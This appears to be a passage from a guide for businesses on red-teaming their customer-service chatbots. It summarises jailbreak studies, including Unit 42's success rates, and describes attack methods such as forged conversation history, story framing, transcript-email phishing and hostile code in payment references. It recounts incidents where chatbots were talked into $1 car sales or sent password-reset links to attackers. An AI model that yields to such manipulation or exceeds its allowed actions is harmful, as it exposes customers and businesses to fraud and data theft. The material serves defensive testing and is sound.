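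The developer usually sees all the shop's traffic under one account and may be unable to tell customers apart, so the shop can more easily block a single abusive customer. If it doesn't, the developer may have to restrict the shop's whole account.

The software that connects a website to the model can have its own weaknesses. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins used by more than 10,000 public websites. Eight of them, used by 8,000 of the sites, didn't protect the conversation history that passes between the visitor and the chatbot. A visitor could invent earlier messages, including fake instructions from the site's owner, which made it three to eight times easier to get unintended behaviour. About 13% of the shopping sites also exposed their chatbots to text from outsiders, such as customer reviews, where an attacker can hide instructions.

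The train company Eurostar had a similar problem. Its server properly checked only the latest message in each conversation, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. Eurostar fixed the flaws that the security firm Pen Test Partners reported, but Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* describes a hostile response to the researchers, which may discourage others from reporting flaws.

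Large suppliers make mistakes too. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google platform for building customer service chatbots, that could have let attackers hijack conversations. A business is unlikely to find such a flaw by testing prompts and can't repair the platform, but it can ask in advance how quickly the supplier will notify it of problems.

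### Unit 42's test of 17 products

Researchers usually test models directly rather than the finished products that customers use. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 such products for *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, which reports results as of November 10, 2024. The team chose the products from a list of the top 50 generative AI websites and used each one's default model.

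The testers had eight goals. Five were to elicit harmful content (malware, self-harm, hatred, weapons and criminal activity), and three were to extract private information (the product's standing instructions, the model's training data and people's personal details). For each goal, the testers tried six kinds of single-message attack and two kinds that build up over several messages. They wrote five prompts for each kind of attack and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 3,400 attempts per goal across all the products. They tested by hand because the websites were hard to test automatically.

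| Goal | Success with one message | Success with several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the easiest) | 28.3% | 54.6% |
| Criminal activity (the hardest of the five harmful types) | 20.7% | 39.5% |
| Standing instructions | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Training data | 0.4% | 0% |
| Personal details | 0% | 0% |

Every product failed against at least some attacks. The table shows a higher average success rate for multi-message attacks than for single-message ones, but the comparison isn't fair because Unit 42 picked the two multi-message attacks that had worked best, while the six single-message attacks included some very weak ones, such as the old DAN prompts, which worked less than 10% of the time. Hiding the request in a story, also a single-message attack, worked between 52.1% and 73.9% of the time, depending on the goal, while the two multi-message attacks averaged 43.2% and 45.9% on harmful content.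 A business that tested only long conversations would have missed the most successful attack.

Unit 42 had expected the products to add strong protection beyond that of the underlying models. The testers didn't try the same prompts on the models alone, so the results can't show how much protection the products added. A business can test its own chatbot and the underlying model with the same prompts. If the chatbot fails as often as the model alone, its instructions and filters aren't stopping these attacks.

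The percentages are a poor guide to chatbots in late 2026, since developers have replaced most of the 2024 models. Unit 42 didn't name the products or their models, so nobody can retest them to measure the change. It also tested popular chat and writing products, which are built for a much wider range of tasks than a shop's chatbot.

Two of the findings are still useful in designing a chatbot. One simple type of attack extracted the standing instructions 9.9% of the time, so a business shouldn't put passwords or unpublished discount codes in them. Unit 42 also recommends setting content filters to their strongest level, which in its earlier research cut attack success by an average of 89.2 percentage points. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, and the strongest setting can also block legitimate questions. For example, a bank's filter might block questions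 about fraud from customers who have just lost money to it.

### When customers talk a chatbot out of its rules

In December 2023 Chris Bakke got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new car for $1. The dealer didn't honour the deal, according to CX Foundation (2026), and The Decoder reported that the chat was disabled afterwards.

The clothing retailer Gap had a similar problem in December 2025, when its chatbot answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany that it was supposed to avoid, according to The Information. Sierra, the startup that supplied the chatbot, blamed a "bad actor" who had tried to jailbreak more than a dozen of its clients' chatbots. Sierra said its abuse detection stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, where the guardrails had been "inadvertently misconfigured", according to EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*.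 Sierra corrected the settings and apologised to Gap, and the chatbot stayed online. Neither report gives a cost, and EMARKETER saw little fallout.

If Sierra's account is right, the same platform protected its other clients and failed for one because of a setting. A business therefore can't tell from a supplier's general test results whether its own chatbot is safe. The Information's reporter also got advice on vodka and magic mushrooms from two software companies' chatbots just by asking, so some businesses may not have set effective limits on topics.

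Fixing one bypass quickly may not prevent others. On May 16, 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its game Fortnite, using models from Google and the voice company ElevenLabs (PinkNews, *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs*, 2025). Players soon got the character to swear and use slurs. Epic said it released a fix within 30 minutes, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, but Insider Gaming reports that players found more ways around the rules.

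A business can also lose money over an answer that nobody tricked the chatbot into giving. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. The airline refused to pay, and a Canadian tribunal found it liable. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that a customer can reasonably trust a chatbot that carries the company's brand. That argument helps Moffatt much more than someone who manipulates a chatbot into selling a car for $1. Harder cases fall between these two. Hinojosa cites a social media post about a small British business that cancelled an order worth thousands of pounds from a customer who had obtained an 80% discount.

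Chatbots that can take actions may do more damage. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in bounties by testing customer service chatbots over a few weekends. Some of the chatbots let customers email themselves a transcript without properly checking who was asking. De Ceukelaire used this to make a company send what was in effect a phishing email from its own address.

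The largest recent case involved Meta's own support chatbot rather than one built on another company's model, but any business could make the same mistake. The tool helped people locked out of Instagram. Attackers asked it to send password reset links for other people's accounts to their own email addresses, and it did. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) attributes this to a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the address belonged to the account. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, which Meta considers an upper bound. The attacks began on April 17, 2026. Meta discovered them on May 31 and disabled the tool the same day.

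Better refusal training would have been an unreliable fix because the attackers' request looked like one a real customer might make. The check belongs in ordinary code that runs regardless of the model's output. A second login step also helped. The attackers said their method failed on accounts that had one, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

### A testing plan for a bank

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot on another company's model, and the chatbot can read a logged-in customer's transactions, change a postal address and waive a late fee. The bank first lists the harms that matter to it and, where it can, limits each one with controls outside the model.

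| Harm | Limit outside the model | What to include in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A customer sees someone else's data | The tool can open only the logged-in customer's records | Requests for a spouse's balance |
| A thief changes an address | The customer must confirm with a code sent to a registered phone | Claims that the phone is lost |
| The chatbot waives too many fees | One waiver of up to £25 per customer per year | False claims that staff approved a refund |
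| The chatbot promises a rate the bank doesn't offer | The website takes rates from a live database | Requests to confirm an invented offer |
| The chatbot produces abuse or unrelated advice | A filter checks each answer | Forbidden requests inside stories and role-play |

With the fee limit, a jailbreak that 1,000 customers copied could cost the bank at most £25,000 a year in waived fees. The limit reduces h, the harm per success in the residual-risk formula, even if the bank can't change how often jailbreaks succeed against the model.

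The tests should also cover text that reaches the chatbot from outsiders. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (August 2026) described a flaw in a real bank's chatbot. An attacker could send a customer a payment with hostile code in the reference line. When the customer asked the chatbot to list the month's transactions, the code could run in the customer's browser and take over the banking session. The bank quickly deployed a fix after the report.

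The bank then writes a fixed test set of 200 prompts. The chatbot should refuse 120 of them and answer the other 80, which include innocent questions that sound suspicious, such as a fraud victim asking how a scam works. Staff run the set through a copy of the whole product whenever the developer, the platform supplier or the bank changes anything. They also run a few of the prompts every night, because the developer may change something without announcing it. Since answers to the same prompt can vary, they send each prompt five times and count it as failed if any answer is wrong.

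With so few prompts, the bank should compare the old and new versions prompt by prompt. Suppose that after an update, the chatbot fails on eight of the 120 forbidden requests that it had passed before, and passes on one that it had failed. If the update had made no real difference, each of those nine changes would be equally likely to be for the better or for the worse. The chance of at least eight being for the worse would be 10/512, or about 2%, so the update has probably weakened the chatbot. If three results had become worse and one better, the chance would be 31%, which is weak evidence. But even one answer that reveals another customer's data is reason enough to stop the release.

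A fixed set can't find new attacks, so people also need to look for them. The bank could use call-centre staff, who know the stories that dishonest customers tell, together with an outside tester. They should use ordinary customer accounts and try to cause the harms in the table. The bank should repeat the exercise at regular intervals and whenever the chatbot gets a new tool. It should get the developer's agreement beforehand, or the developer might mistake the exercise for real misuse of the bank's account.

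Someone on every shift should be able to switch the chatbot off without asking the supplier or waiting for a meeting. They should also be able to take smaller steps, such as disabling the address tool while the chatbot goes on answering questions. The exercise can include a surprise call at three in the morning to the person on duty. A fast switch can still be used too late, as in Meta's case, where the attacks had gone on for 44 days before the company used it. The bank should therefore monitor the number of actions its chatbot takes, such as address changes per day, as well as its conversations.

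### What the rules require

In the European Union, the heaviest testing duties fall on a few model developers, not on businesses such as banks that only rent a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. GPAI Safeguards, a compliance website, lists adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity among the extra duties for such models. The European Commission's Code of Practice offers their developers a voluntary way to comply, and the people who drafted its safety chapter expected those duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

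A developer that signs the code carries out a full risk assessment before release. Throughout the model's life, it also runs lighter tests at "trigger points", which it must define and justify. These can depend on time, computing power or who has access, so the code sets no single testing interval. According to the law firm BCLP, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Gap incident was far less serious than either. The safety chapter covers models, not the systems other companies build with them, so a developer can comply fully without anyone having tested the bank's tools.

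The bank has more duties if it uses AI for something the Act classes as high-risk, such as assessing credit. The provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after release and report serious incidents, and a business that uses the system must monitor how it works in practice. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply to credit assessment and the other uses in the Act's Annex III from December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A chatbot that only explains fees and lists transactions would normally fall outside these rules.

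The law firm Steptoe notes that the postponement left in place the rules for general-purpose models and the transparency duties that generally began on August 2, 2026. The transparency duties include telling people they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious.

The regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers providers whose systems weren't meant for this if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the regulation's explanatory text, providers are expected to correct reported misuse, "including circumvention of such measures". This comes close to a legal duty to fix jailbreaks that produce this kind of content, and it isn't limited to the largest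 developers. A shop that launches its own image tool for trying on clothes could be a provider, and should test whether users can make the tool undress people.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for businesses. Its AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. A companion document on generative AI, from July 2024, suggests monitoring after release and red-teaming for attacks such as prompt injection. Neither document sets a fixed interval for red-team exercises. The framework also recommends that an organisation decide in advance who is responsible for deactivating a system that doesn't work as intended.
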